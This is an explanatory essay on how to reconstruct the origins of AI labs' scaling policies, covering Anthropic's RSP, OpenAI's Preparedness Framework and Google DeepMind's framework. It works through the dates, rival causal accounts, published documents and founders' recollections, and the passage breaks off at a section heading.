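# Sources for reconstructing how AI labs' scaling policies originated

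## Scaling policies and the question of who caused them

A scaling policy is a company's published rule that makes further development or release of its AI models depend on tests of what the models can do and on safeguards that match the results. "Scaling" here means making models more capable, mostly by training them with more computing power. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), on 19 September 2023. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, followed with its Preparedness Framework on 18 December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024.

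People disagree about what caused these policies. Safety researchers and founders inside the companies had worried about dangerous AI for years and may simply have acted on that worry. But the policies also came out during and just after the 2023 surge in public and government attention to AI risk that followed ChatGPT's release, and the companies may have written them in response. For anyone who wants more such rules, the answer bears on whether it helps to have the right people inside the companies or to press the companies from outside. The companies made these decisions in private, so researchers have to reconstruct what led to them.

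### How a scaling policy works

In its first RSP, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASL), loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous pathogens. It put its models of the time at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if access to it substantially raised the risk of someone deliberately causing a catastrophe, compared with what that person could do with search engines and textbooks. Anthropic took a catastrophe to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model would also reach ASL-3 if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic planned to test first for help with biological weapons.

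The main safeguard behind this threshold is security against theft. A model's weights are the numbers it has learned in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model and train it to stop refusing dangerous requests. Anthropic therefore committed to strengthen its security before training an ASL-3 model, enough that hackers, terrorists and industrial spies would be unlikely to get the weights and a state could get them only at significant expense. It could release the model only if world-class experts had also tried and failed to get the model to help with catastrophic misuse.

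The policy also required Anthropic to run its tests after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of training effort that also counts better methods, and every three months regardless. It set the warning threshold about sixfold in effective compute below the level of real concern. Because that margin was wider than the gap between tests, a model just under the threshold at one test should still be below the level of concern at the next. If a model crossed the threshold and the security measures were ready, training would continue. If they were not ready, the company would stop training and determine whether the test had been too cautious. If it had not, training would stay stopped until the safeguards existed.

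In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, Karnofsky (2024) reduced scaling policies to a formula: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the company delays if necessary. He found roughly this formula in all three companies' documents. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI (2023) graded models from "low" to "critical" in four categories of risk. With safeguards in place, a model had to be at "medium" or below to be released and at "high" or below to be developed further. Google DeepMind set "critical capability levels" but, as Karnofsky pointed out, did not at first specify which safeguards each level required.

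The date a company's scaling policy began depends on what counts as one, because companies had parts of a policy before they had a whole one. ARC Evals, the outside evaluation group that developed and promoted the RSP scheme, took the name METR in December 2023. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* sets out five components: limits on capability, protections, evaluations, a planned response (including a pause), and accountability. In an update for the UK government, OpenAI (2023) described a Deployment Safety Board, run jointly with Microsoft, which had to approve the release of models above a certain capability and had reviewed GPT-4. The board had no say over whether to train a model, and OpenAI claimed only that it had "some of the features" of a responsible scaling policy. Counting the board as a scaling policy moves the start of OpenAI's effort from autumn 2023 to before GPT-4's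 release in March 2023.

### The order of events

- 30 November 2022: OpenAI released ChatGPT.
- 22 March 2023: the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, issued an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.
- 30 May 2023: the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.
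- 21 July 2023: the White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as ANSI's *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023) reported the same day. They included security testing before release and the sharing of information about risks, according to EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023).
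- September 2023: Michelle Donelan, the UK's Technology Secretary, asked leading AI companies to set out their safety policies. Anthropic published its RSP on the 19th, and ARC Evals described the general scheme on the 26th.
- 27 October 2023: six companies published their answers to Donelan, according to the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. OpenAI's update, dated a day earlier, announced that a Preparedness Framework was on its way.
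- 1 and 2 November 2023: the UK held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, on the dates in the UK Government's *AI Safety Summit 2023*.
- 18 December 2023: OpenAI published the Preparedness Framework.
- 17 May 2024: Google DeepMind published the Frontier Safety Framework, four days before a second AI summit opened in Seoul.

Every scaling policy on the list comes after ChatGPT. One would expect this timing if the surge caused the policies, but also if a few people had started on them in 2022 and needed a year to finish.

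### Four accounts of the cause

Those who credit the insiders can begin with the companies' own statements. Anthropic wrote in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, part of its reply to the UK government, that it was "unilaterally adopting" the RSP. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, whose account of the policy's origins goes back to late 2022, gave a technical motive at the Bletchley summit. He told delegates in *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit* that the challenges of measuring AI risks had led the company to develop the policy. METR wrote that RSPs were a first step that "safety-concerned labs could take themselves", and that it had not designed them for policymakers. But METR revised the paragraph containing that statement on 26 October 2023, after readers worried that it was offering RSPs as a substitute for regulation, so the statement may reflect the debate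 in October more than METR's plan in September.

ARC Evals was not part of any of the companies, which is awkward for the insider account. The account works only if "insiders" includes a circle of safety researchers that extended beyond individual companies. There is some reason to think such a circle existed. Karnofsky worked with ARC Evals in 2023 to define and promote responsible scaling policies, and he is married to Anthropic's president.

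The surge account starts from public pressure. After ChatGPT, reporters, legislators and the public wanted to know what the labs would do about the dangers their own leaders described, and the March letter had proposed a pause. A promise to pause under stated conditions was a good reply to a demand to pause at once. METR pitched its scheme both to people who wanted moratoriums on AI development and to people who thought it too early to worry, roughly the two camps in that year's public argument. Karnofsky, who was there, recalled little discussion of such ideas before the first companies published theirs in late 2023. The surge explains the form of the reply less well. The pressure fell on every large AI company at about the same time, yet only Anthropic had published a scaling policy by September. Public alarm also doesn't by itself lead to capability thresholds with matching safeguards,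 since the companies could have offered ethics boards or a licensing scheme instead.

Government requests are a more specific form of outside pressure, traceable to named parties and dates. The UK asked companies about nine areas of safety, and the UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) lists "responsible capability scaling" first. OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness* presents the company's new Preparedness team and planned policy alongside the July commitments and its contribution to the summit. Anthropic came close to naming the UK government as a cause. It praised the government for advocating capability scaling, said that it agreed and wanted all frontier developers to adopt such policies, and then wrote that "This motivated the publication" of the RSP. "This" could mean the government's advocacy or Anthropic's own conviction, and the two readings support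 opposite accounts of what caused the policy.

There are two problems with giving governments most of the credit. The British request was clearly not enough, since six companies answered it but only three had detailed scaling policies when the Seoul summit met the following May, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). It is also not obvious that the idea began with ministers. The UK Government said in October 2023 that several companies were already putting capability scaling into action. METR had said in September that it had been "consulting with several parties" on the idea, with a footnote citing both a speech by Donelan and Anthropic's announcement. If Donelan's department took the idea from ARC Evals, her request was partly the safety researchers' own proposal, which the government was passing back to the companies.

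Competition could have led companies to adopt scaling policies in two ways. A company may copy a rival because it looks careless without a policy, and because the rival has already done the drafting. Or it may move first to win customers, recruits or influence over later rules. When Anthropic announced its RSP, it said it hoped for a "race to the top", in which competition would push companies to solve safety problems. OpenAI acknowledged other organisations' RSPs when it published its own framework three months later. Copying cannot explain Anthropic's policy, which was the first. Competition can also discourage caution, and one of METR's listed worries was that cautious developers would slow down while incautious ones rushed ahead.

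These accounts could all be partly right. Researchers at ARC Evals and Anthropic might have worked out the design, and the surge might have helped them persuade executives who would otherwise have put it off. A summit might have supplied a deadline, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind might then not have wanted to be seen without a policy. In that case, there would be no single cause. It is more useful to ask what would have changed without one of the factors. Without the surge, for example, there might have been no policy, a weaker one, or the same one a year later.

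Progress in the models may also have prompted both the insiders' work and, later, the surge in public concern. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT came out, so some people in the field had seen a much stronger model well before the public had reason for alarm.

### Five questions in place of one

"Who caused the policy?" runs together at least five questions, and the evidence for each is different.

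1. Who had the idea? Anthropic credited ARC Evals with originating the framework, and METR credited Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who founded the Alignment Research Center, ARC Evals' parent organisation, with much of its content. The newsletter Transformer later spread the credit more widely, to METR, Christiano, Karnofsky and the UK government among others.
2. Who wrote the text? In Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* the company named eight people who developed it and seven who led the work.
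3. Who got it adopted? Anthropic's board formally approved the RSP. A board's approval gives the last step, and somebody had to bring the proposal to the board and argue for it.
4. Why did it appear when it did? Here the evidence is mostly a matter of dates, and dates invite guessing. After Google DeepMind published its framework, one commentator, in *DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, hoped that the company had been rushing to get something out before Seoul. Semafor's *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models* confirms that the company planned to discuss the framework there. That makes the guess reasonable and tells nobody what the motive was.
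5. Why did other companies follow? Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024), in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, wrote that Google DeepMind was following the "emerging approach" of responsible capability scaling, which is the British government's name for the idea. At Seoul sixteen companies promised policies of this kind, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, in a 2025 edition, covers twelve.

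A good source on one of these questions may not help with another. Anthropic's announcement of the RSP is direct evidence that the board approved it and that the company credited ARC Evals with the framework, but it doesn't name an author or explain why Anthropic chose September. The list of names in Google DeepMind's framework is strong evidence of who did the work, but it doesn't show which of the fifteen people originally wanted a policy, or whether someone above them had asked for one.

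The reason is partly that each person knows only some of what happened. An outside researcher who helped design the scheme knows where the design came from but may have no idea what persuaded the board. A minister knows what her department asked for but not what the company had already drafted when the letter arrived. People also write for different purposes. Acknowledgements give credit, and government press releases are meant to show that the government got results. It is a mistake to infer one answer from another. If ARC Evals had the idea, it doesn't follow that safety researchers caused the policy, because the idea could have had no effect until the politics changed.

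### Weighing a source

Historians call a document made at the time of the event it describes a contemporaneous record. Anthropic's letter to the UK government of 5 October 2023, which the company mentions in *Our response to the UK Government's internal AI safety policy enquiries*, is a contemporaneous record of its position that autumn. A retrospective account is a description that a participant or witness gives later from memory, such as Karnofsky's remark of September 2024 about how little discussion there had been. Sources are independent if their knowledge of an event does not come from one another or from a shared origin. Anthropic and ARC Evals worked on the RSP together, so when both say that the scheme began with ARC Evals, that is closer to one source than to two.

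If the insider account is right, the files should contain work on something like a scaling policy from before the surge, that is, from before 30 November 2022. This might be a draft, a budget for capability tests with consequences attached, or messages in which executives agree to write a policy. Such documents could also exist if the other accounts are right, but those accounts give no reason to expect them.

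If the surge mattered most, drafting should begin in the first half of 2023, and people arguing for a policy should cite the open letters, hearings or press coverage. If the requests mattered most, drafts should start or change direction after July or September 2023. If competition mattered most, staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind should cite Anthropic's policy as a reason to hurry.

Stephen Van Evera, a political scientist, named two tests of a hypothesis that apply here. A hypothesis must pass a hoop test to survive, but passing does little to confirm it. If insiders started the policy before the surge, somebody in their circle must have been thinking about capability thresholds in 2022, so a thorough search that found nobody would refute the claim. Passing a smoking-gun test strongly confirms a hypothesis, but failing does little to weaken it. A reliably dated Anthropic draft from October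 2022, with a capability threshold, a matching safeguard and a plan to publish, would strongly confirm the insider account in this way.

Even that draft would leave some of the five questions open. It would nearly settle who had the idea and be strong evidence of who wrote the text, but the company might still have kept the paper to itself for years if nobody outside had started asking. Failing to find a draft would prove little while most of the companies' files stay closed. Most evidence falls between the two tests, so the final weighing uses likelihood ratios, which measure how many times more probable a piece of evidence is under one hypothesis than under its rival.

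### The kinds of source

The published record consists of the policies themselves, the companies' announcements, and their letters to governments. Founders and policy authors have also given their recollections in interviews, talks and essays, and former employees have given testimony. Reporters wrote at length about OpenAI's board crisis of November 2023, when the directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company he helped found, went through discovery, in which each side can compel the other to hand over internal documents, such as emails, and can take depositions, the sworn testimony that witnesses give outside the courtroom. The remaining sources are private memos and messages, some of which people leaked and others of which they withheld or deleted.

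## Dating the policies from published documents

Published documents are the natural place to begin, because anyone can read them and most carry a date. If a company publishes an idea on 8 March, somebody there had it by then, but they may have thought of it a week or two years earlier. Historians call this kind of limit a *terminus ante quem*, the latest date by which a thing must have existed. A document's citations also set an earliest date for the finished text, a *terminus post quem*, because nobody can have finished it before the newest thing it cites existed. The idea itself may be older than that.

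The procedure has five steps.

1. Find the earliest version. This means searching for the idea in other words, since a company may have described a scaling policy before anyone had a name for it.
2. Fix its date from an archive copy. The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine stores copies of web pages with the time it made each one, and a copy proves that the text was public by then. The date on a live page is only the publisher's claim.
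3. Read the acknowledgements, footnotes and links. Authors often put there what they leave out of the main text, such as who helped and whom else they were talking to.
4. Compare the versions line by line, including those the company calls minor updates.
5. Write down two dates, the latest by which the idea existed and the best estimate of when someone conceived it, and keep the evidence for each apart.

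The UK Government's list of company safety policies shows why archive copies matter. The page is dated 27 October 2023, but it carries a notice attributing it to "the 2022 to 2024 Sunak Conservative government". Nobody could have written that in 2023, so someone changed the page after its printed date. The page also lists seven companies, while the government's press release of the same day names all of them except Inflection. Perhaps the press office left Inflection out, or perhaps the company sent its policy late and an official added it. A copy captured on 27 October would probably show which happened.

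Web addresses change as well. *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum* (Kaplan, 2023), written in December 2023 by Anthropic's chief science officer, cites the RSP at an address on a different server from the one that holds it now. ARC Evals' old address now opens METR's current list of posts. The Wayback Machine indexes its copies by address, so an old footnote like Kaplan's is often the quickest way to find an early copy.

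### Anthropic from March to September 2023

Anthropic's earliest post describing a scaling policy appears to be *Core views on AI safety*, an essay dated 8 March 2023 on why the company exists and how it does research. In a passage about the trade-offs of working with the most advanced models, Anthropic wrote that it would soon make "externally legible commitments to only develop models beyond a certain capability threshold" if it could meet safety standards. It also planned to let an independent organisation evaluate its models.

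Those twelve quoted words come close to defining a scaling policy, and their date rules out several possible origins for it. Anthropic announced the plan two weeks before the open letter asking for a pause, more than four months before the White House commitments and about six months before the British request. None of these can have prompted the plan, although any of them might have affected the policy's final text and publication date. The word "plan" also implies some earlier discussion inside the company.

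The essay is consistent with both the insider account and the surge account, because Anthropic could have had the idea of capability thresholds before November 2022 or in the weeks after. Anthropic published the essay fourteen weeks after ChatGPT came out, writing that "as more people have become aware of AI progress, it feels timely" to set out its views. This explains why the essay appeared that spring, but not why Anthropic wanted capability thresholds, which it may have wanted for a long time.

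All of this assumes that the sentence was in the essay from the start. The September 2023 RSP links to the essay, so the essay existed by then, but the link doesn't show what it said at the time. It would have been odd for Anthropic to add the sentence later without saying so. Still, the case for an early date rests on that one sentence, so anyone who relies on it should find a copy of the essay from the spring of 2023.

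The March sentence does not mention safety levels, a schedule of tests or ARC Evals. Those came with the RSP on 19 September. The RSP links to the White House commitments of 21 July and an ARC Evals report of 1 August, so Anthropic completed the final text after those dates. The best published evidence for when drafting began is *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit* (Amodei, 2023), delivered to governments six weeks after the RSP came out. Amodei said he had spent 10 to 20 per cent of his time on the policy for three months, writing several drafts from scratch and devising the safety levels himself, and that a co-founder had spent half of theirs. If those three months ran up to publication, serious drafting began around the middle of June, after the statement on extinction risk and before the White House commitments. The published record does not show what happened to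 the plan between March and June.

The RSP also has some signs of haste. In the definition of ASL-3, the level at which stricter safeguards begin, Anthropic left an unfilled placeholder in square brackets where it refers readers to an appendix. It also describes the five test tasks in that appendix as placeholders, and it bases its security measures on a RAND report that had not yet come out. A deadline would explain all three, but so would ordinary carelessness and the newness of the field, so they are only slight evidence that some outside event fixed the date.

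The March plan gave an outside evaluator the same prominence as the thresholds. By September, the Alignment Research Center, ARC Evals' parent, had helped to test a model similar to Claude 2, but Anthropic mentioned external audits only in a tentative sketch of what ASL-4 might require. The published texts contain no explanation for why this part of the plan shrank during drafting.

### Who thanked whom

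Anthropic's announcement and the policy itself, both published on 19 September, credit different influences. In the announcement, Anthropic credited ARC Evals with "originating and spearheading" the broader framework that had inspired its approach, and didn't mention government proposals. In the policy, Anthropic wrote that it had designed its commitments in the spirit of both the framework "being developed by Paul Christiano and ARC Evals" and emerging government proposals in the UK, EU and US. It gave the two equal weight, but didn't identify any of the government proposals or say what it had taken from them.

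The credit to ARC Evals deserves more weight because it is specific and Amodei repeated it at the summit, where he said that the Alignment Research Center had first suggested such policies. Companies also tend to claim good ideas as their own, so crediting another organization is some evidence of sincerity. That evidence isn't strong, because a safety rule looks less self-serving if an independent nonprofit thought of it.

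The phrase "being developed" in the acknowledgements indicates that Anthropic worked from ARC Evals' general scheme before it was finished. The publication dates alone would suggest the reverse, that ARC Evals generalised from Anthropic's example, because Anthropic's policy came out a week before ARC Evals described the scheme. Neither set of acknowledgements establishes whether ARC Evals was also behind the plan that Anthropic announced in March.

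ARC Evals, now METR, claimed less for itself in its own post of 26 September. It thanked Karnofsky and Chris Painter for help with framing and language, and acknowledged "large numbers of people who have worked on similar ideas". It also allowed that different parties might mean different things by "responsible scaling". The acknowledgement of so many people fits an origin among a circle of safety researchers better than one in a single organisation or with a single inventor.

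The most informative line in the post is probably the footnote on whom ARC Evals had been consulting, which cites Donelan, Anthropic and a press release from a California state senator. ARC Evals seems to have consulted all three. If so, it was talking to a cabinet minister's office, a company and a legislator at about the same time, and their apparent agreement may have come from one adviser. The footnote doesn't date the conversations, so it doesn't establish whether ARC Evals had reached Donelan's department before she wrote to the companies. Without that, we can't tell whether her request was partly ARC Evals' idea.

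ARC Evals also thought it realistic that more than one developer would adopt a reasonably strong policy within "a few months". OpenAI adopted one in December. The forecast may have been a good guess, or ARC Evals may already have known what other companies were drafting.

An earlier version of the scheme may appear in a response to a US government consultation on AI accountability, listed among METR's posts and dated 11 June 2023. If the response contains thresholds with matching safeguards, the latest possible date for ARC Evals' idea moves back by more than three months, to about when Anthropic began drafting.

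### The British request and the replies

According to the press release of 27 October, the companies were responding to a request that Donelan made "last month", meaning September. The government did not give the exact day. Anthropic published its RSP on 19 September, so the request may have come before or after it.

The missing day is of limited importance, because the letter could not have started the work on the RSP even if it went out on 1 September. By Amodei's account, the drafting was then more than two months old, and Anthropic had announced the plan half a year earlier. A letter sent that early could still have hurried the policy along or settled a date already under discussion. A letter sent on 25 September would have been too late to affect the RSP, though the earlier speeches and private conversations with officials might have affected it.

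Anthropic described its relations with the British government differently to that government and to the US Senate. Its October reply to the government contains the ambiguous sentence that can be read as making British advocacy a motive for the RSP. In December, Kaplan told the Senate in writing that senior British officials had given encouraging "feedback" and were calling for *other* developers to propose similar mechanisms. In his version, the officials were responding to a policy Anthropic already had. His footnote cites a Politico article of 25 September, six days after the RSP. Each statement suited its readers, since governments like to hear that they had influence, and senators considering legislation might be impressed that a foreign government had admired the company's work. Kaplan's account is clearer and fits the dates.

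In a Commons debate on 9 November, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023), a minister told MPs, "We secured the publication of the main AI companies' safety policies". This is fair if "policies" means the replies, which the companies wrote because the government had asked. It isn't true of Anthropic's scaling policy, which had been public for more than five weeks when the replies appeared. "Safety policy" can mean either a letter describing what a company does or a rule that binds it, and a researcher who doesn't separate the two will give the summit too much credit.

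A later answer in the UK Parliament confuses the order further by saying that seven companies published their policies in response to the government's overview of safety practices, though the overview and the policies came out on the same day. The companies had probably seen drafts, since the UK Government described the overview as drawing together thinking from companies, academics and civil society groups that had collaborated on it throughout. The overview is therefore a poor independent source. If its section on capability scaling resembles Anthropic's RSP, officials may have learned from Anthropic, or both may have learned from ARC Evals.

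The same caution applies to studies that compare the two texts. *Responsible Scaling*, by Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, evaluated Anthropic's policy against the British guidance. This is a reasonable way to judge how good the policy was, but it would be a bad way to trace influence. The policy came first, so a gap between the two can't mean that Anthropic ignored the guidance.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

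OpenAI published something like the bare idea twelve days before Anthropic's essay. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, dated 24 February 2023, Sam Altman called for public standards on when a company should stop a training run or decide that a model is safe to release. Altman was recommending standards for the field, while Anthropic was promising a rule for itself. The two statements show that the idea of stopping at some point was circulating at both companies by early March 2023, but they don't show that either company got it from the other.

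OpenAI's next firm date is 26 October 2023, when it announced its Preparedness team and said that a policy was coming. The Preparedness Framework followed 53 days later. OpenAI had therefore decided to write a policy by the time of the announcement, and possibly earlier. But the announcement came after both Anthropic's RSP and the British request, with about five weeks in which either could have influenced the company. We can't tell from the dates whether OpenAI was copying a rival or responding to a government. In December it acknowledged other organisations' policies, which shows that it had read them and is slight evidence of copying. There is about equally strong evidence that it was responding to the request, because it made the October announcement alongside its reply to the government.

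People at Google DeepMind had the idea for a scaling policy at least a year before the company adopted one. In May 2023 Shevlane, Farquhar, Garfinkel and colleagues argued in the paper *Model evaluation for extreme risks* that developers should test models for dangerous capabilities and base decisions about training, release and security on the results, which is most of a scaling policy. The company published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, and Allan Dafoe, an author of the paper, was also an author of the post that introduced it. The dates don't explain why adoption took so long or why it came when it did. In that year two rivals published policies and the British government asked for one, and Google DeepMind published its framework days before a second summit.

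The paper's authors included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as Paul Christiano, whom ARC Evals later credited with much of the RSP scheme. Because at least some staff at all three companies had signed the same argument by May 2023, later recollections from each company that the idea had been "in the air" would not be independent evidence.

### What company posts leave out

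A company publishes reasons that it is happy for customers, regulators and staff to read. It would not write that it had adopted a safety policy to look responsible before a summit, even if that were true. A stated concern for safety therefore does little to separate the rival accounts, because the company would be expected to state it whether or not it was the real motive. Admissions that reflect badly on the company are more useful. When it revised its policy in October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities. Even then, the company chose which failures to report and judged for itself that they had posed minimal risk.

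Published posts also don't show the debate behind them. Amodei mentioned several drafts, but Anthropic published only one, and the version history in the first RSP has a single entry, "Initial version". A reader can't tell whether a June draft was stricter, whether someone on the board wanted a weaker one, or whether the security team objected to promises it would have to keep. The internal drafts that would resolve these questions are not public.

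Some of these documents changed after publication. When ARC Evals edited its September post a month later, it said so and linked to the original. A change that Anthropic made to the RSP is harder to follow. In the 2023 policy, the company promised to define the tests that mark the start of ASL-4 before it trained any ASL-3 model, and to do the same at each higher level. Amodei repeated this promise to the governments at Bletchley. Version 2.1, of 31 March 2025, replaced it with a commitment to reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever Anthropic upgraded its safeguards. Anthropic's stated reason was that dangerous capabilities don't come grouped in neat levels. The old promise would have begun to bind at about the time Anthropic first activated its ASL-3 safeguards, in May 2025.

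The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) plainly records the decision to drop the commitment. Anthropic's website, however, describes version 2.1 as "minor updates" and mentions the new commitment but not the dropped one. The site provides a marked-up comparison for version 2.2, which altered a footnote, but none for 2.1. A researcher who relied on the website or started with an edition published after March 2025 could easily assume that the 2023 policy never included the dropped commitment.

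### How the 2026 rewrite describes 2023

A company can change how it explains a policy's purpose as well as the policy's text. In the first version of the RSP, Anthropic called the policy a public commitment and expected its ASL-3 requirements to be "difficult, binding constraints". It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause in training. A month later, in its reply to the British government, Anthropic called the commitment to pause perhaps the most notable thing about the policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) opens by describing the original as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The same description opens version 2.1, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), and remains in version 2.2, which has the same title and dates from May 2025.

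On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with one that no longer promised to keep the full set of safeguards regardless of what its competitors did. In the post explaining the change, Anthropic presented the 2023 policy as a "theory of change". It had hoped that the policy would press it to build safeguards in time, that other companies would adopt similar policies, that reaching a threshold would persuade others of the danger, and that governments would be ready to help by the time the safeguards became too hard for one company. Anthropic judged that the first two hopes had largely come true and the others had not. This account makes the policy an experiment with mixed results and the revision a sensible next step, though the policy can also be described as a promise that Anthropic had stopped keeping in its original form.

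The new description has some basis in the 2023 texts. Anthropic wrote of a "race to the top" in September 2023, and Amodei told the summit that such policies were a prototype for regulation. The hope of using thresholds to persuade others is harder to find in those texts, where a threshold is mainly a limit on Anthropic's own training. Anthropic also did not entirely disown the older description, acknowledging in the April 2026 edition that its previous policy had committed it to reducing the risks of its own models whatever other developers did. Karnofsky wrote in a personal post on the rewrite, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that there had always been language allowing Anthropic to revise key commitments if rivals did not make similar ones. The nearest passage in the 2023 policy is narrower, allowing Anthropic to loosen the policy in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling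 so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent.

If the RSP was chiefly a promise of self-restraint, it probably originated with people who feared what their own models might do, but if it was chiefly a way to influence other companies and governments, the politics of 2023 were part of its purpose from the start. The 2023 texts support a mixture of the two, with more emphasis on self-restraint. The 2026 post is good evidence of what Anthropic wanted readers to think in 2026, but much weaker evidence about 2023.

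The historical claims in Anthropic's post also need checking against publication dates. Anthropic wrote that the RSP had encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks "within a few months". OpenAI took three months, but Google DeepMind took almost eight, and its staff had published the underlying argument before the RSP existed. The post doesn't mention ARC Evals, so a reader who started there would not learn that Anthropic had once credited ARC Evals with originating the scheme.

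## Reading the recollections of founders and policy authors

Anthropic had a plan for capability thresholds by 8 March 2023, and its published documents don't trace the plan back any further. To learn where it came from, a researcher has to turn to the people who made it. Several of them have described its origins in interviews and essays, mostly a year or more later.

The most detailed account is in *Building Anthropic*, a video conversation among the company's founders that Anthropic released in December 2024. One founder asks whose idea the RSP was, adding "Was you and Paul?", and Dario Amodei agrees. He says that he and Paul Christiano first discussed it in late 2022. They initially considered capping scaling at some point until researchers had solved certain safety problems. Stopping at a single point and later restarting seemed strange, so they replaced the cap with a series of thresholds,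 each with its own tests and with stricter safety and security measures. They also thought a third party should design the scheme, because companies would be less likely to adopt one that came from a rival. Christiano designed it while Anthropic worked on how its own version would operate. Amodei says Anthropic announced its policy "within a month or two" after Christiano announced the concept.

Amodei could be right about some of this and wrong about the rest, so each part needs its own check.

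### Checking Amodei's account

The transcript in circulation doesn't label the speakers, so identifying Amodei takes some inference. The context supports the identification, since a little later another founder attributes the big ideas behind the policy to "Dario and Paul and Sam and Jared". Anyone who quotes the exchange should still check the voice against the video.

The questioner supplied the two names, which makes this a leading question. Courts are wary of leading questions because it is easy to say yes to them. That matters less here because the questioner was a founder who probably knew the story already, and Anthropic had credited Christiano in 2023. Amodei volunteered the date, the abandoned cap and the reason for using a third party, so those parts are more clearly his own memory.

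The date is the most important part of Amodei's recollection and also the vaguest. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. If "late 2022" means October to December, the conversation could have happened in mid-October, before the surge in public attention, or just before Christmas, three weeks after the surge began. Amodei's phrase is therefore not evidence that the insiders had the idea before the surge.

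Amodei's remarks in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, recorded in 2025, make the earlier date a little more likely. He said that Anthropic had a first version of Claude shortly before ChatGPT came out, but held it back for roughly six months because the company was unsure about safety and didn't want to start a race. Someone facing that decision had reason to think about limits before the public took any interest. But the decision was about releasing a model, while the cap applied to training. Amodei might also have become more interested in limits once OpenAI had started the race he was worried about.

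An interviewer could narrow down the date by asking whether ChatGPT was already out when he and Christiano had the conversation. People can often remember which of two events came first even when they can't date either. A calendar entry or a message from that autumn would be better evidence.

Documents from 2023 give some support to Amodei's memory that a single limit came before a series. In its March essay, Anthropic wrote of developing models beyond "a certain capability threshold", in the singular, and the policy it published in September had several levels. This is weak evidence, since it relies heavily on one phrase.

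The order he gives for the announcements is harder to reconcile with the record, because Anthropic published its policy a week before ARC Evals described the general scheme. There are at least three explanations.

- By "announced" he may have meant that Christiano circulated the scheme privately. Counting back a month or two from 19 September gives a date between mid-July and mid-August, when Anthropic was probably already drafting. In its policy, Anthropic described the framework as still "being developed", so its staff must have known something of the scheme before ARC Evals published it.
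- There may have been an earlier public statement, such as ARC Evals' June response to the US government. That would make the gap more than three months, which someone speaking off the cuff might shorten.
- He may have the order wrong. The plan was for the third party to go first, and after two years it would be easy to remember the plan in place of what happened.

Private circulation seems the most likely of these, because it also explains how Anthropic could credit a scheme before anyone had published it. But it fits poorly with the word "announced", which Amodei uses for both Christiano's step and Anthropic's own.

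The remark about a third party makes Anthropic's 2023 acknowledgement of ARC Evals weaker evidence of who had the idea. If Anthropic thought rivals would be more willing to adopt a scheme from an independent group, it had a practical reason to credit ARC Evals. But ARC Evals did contribute to the scheme itself. Amodei said Christiano did the design work and many features changed along the way, and METR credited Christiano with much of the content.

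The tactic also resembles one the founders had used before. In the same video they recall *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that Amodei wrote with Chris Olah and others. One of them describes it as an exercise in building consensus. He says that he spoke to 20 researchers at Google Brain and that the group looked for credible authors at several institutions. Having promoted one idea through a coalition, the founders might well have done so again.

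Amodei's accounts of the drafting differ slightly, though both can be true. In November 2023 he told the governments at Bletchley that he had written "multiple drafts from scratch". In the video he remembers "at least one draft", among several. The Bletchley statement came only weeks after the work, which counts in its favour, but he was also telling his audience that executives ought to be deeply involved, so he had a reason to stress his own effort. In the video he was sitting with people who had worked on the policy themselves and would have noticed an exaggeration.

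### How far to trust a two-year-old memory

In January 1986, the morning after the space shuttle Challenger broke apart, the psychologists Ulric Neisser and Nicole Harsch had 106 students at Emory University write down how they had heard the news. About two and a half years later, they asked 44 of the students again. They scored each new account out of seven for how well it matched the original on points such as where the student had been and who had told them. The average score was just under three. Eleven students scored zero and only three got everything right, yet the 44 students' average confidence rating was more than four out of five. The share who remembered first hearing the news from television rose from about a fifth to nearly half.

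Amodei was speaking about two years after the conversation he described. He had some advantages over the students, because the RSP had been part of his job ever since and his colleagues could correct him. But retelling a story can reinforce a mistake as easily as a fact. A conversation is also harder to date than an explosion, and this one may have resembled many others, since Amodei and Christiano had both worked at OpenAI and had been thinking about AI safety for years. The students did worst on the kind of detail that matters here, such as who had told them and how they first found out, and their confidence did not predict their accuracy.

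### What the other accounts add

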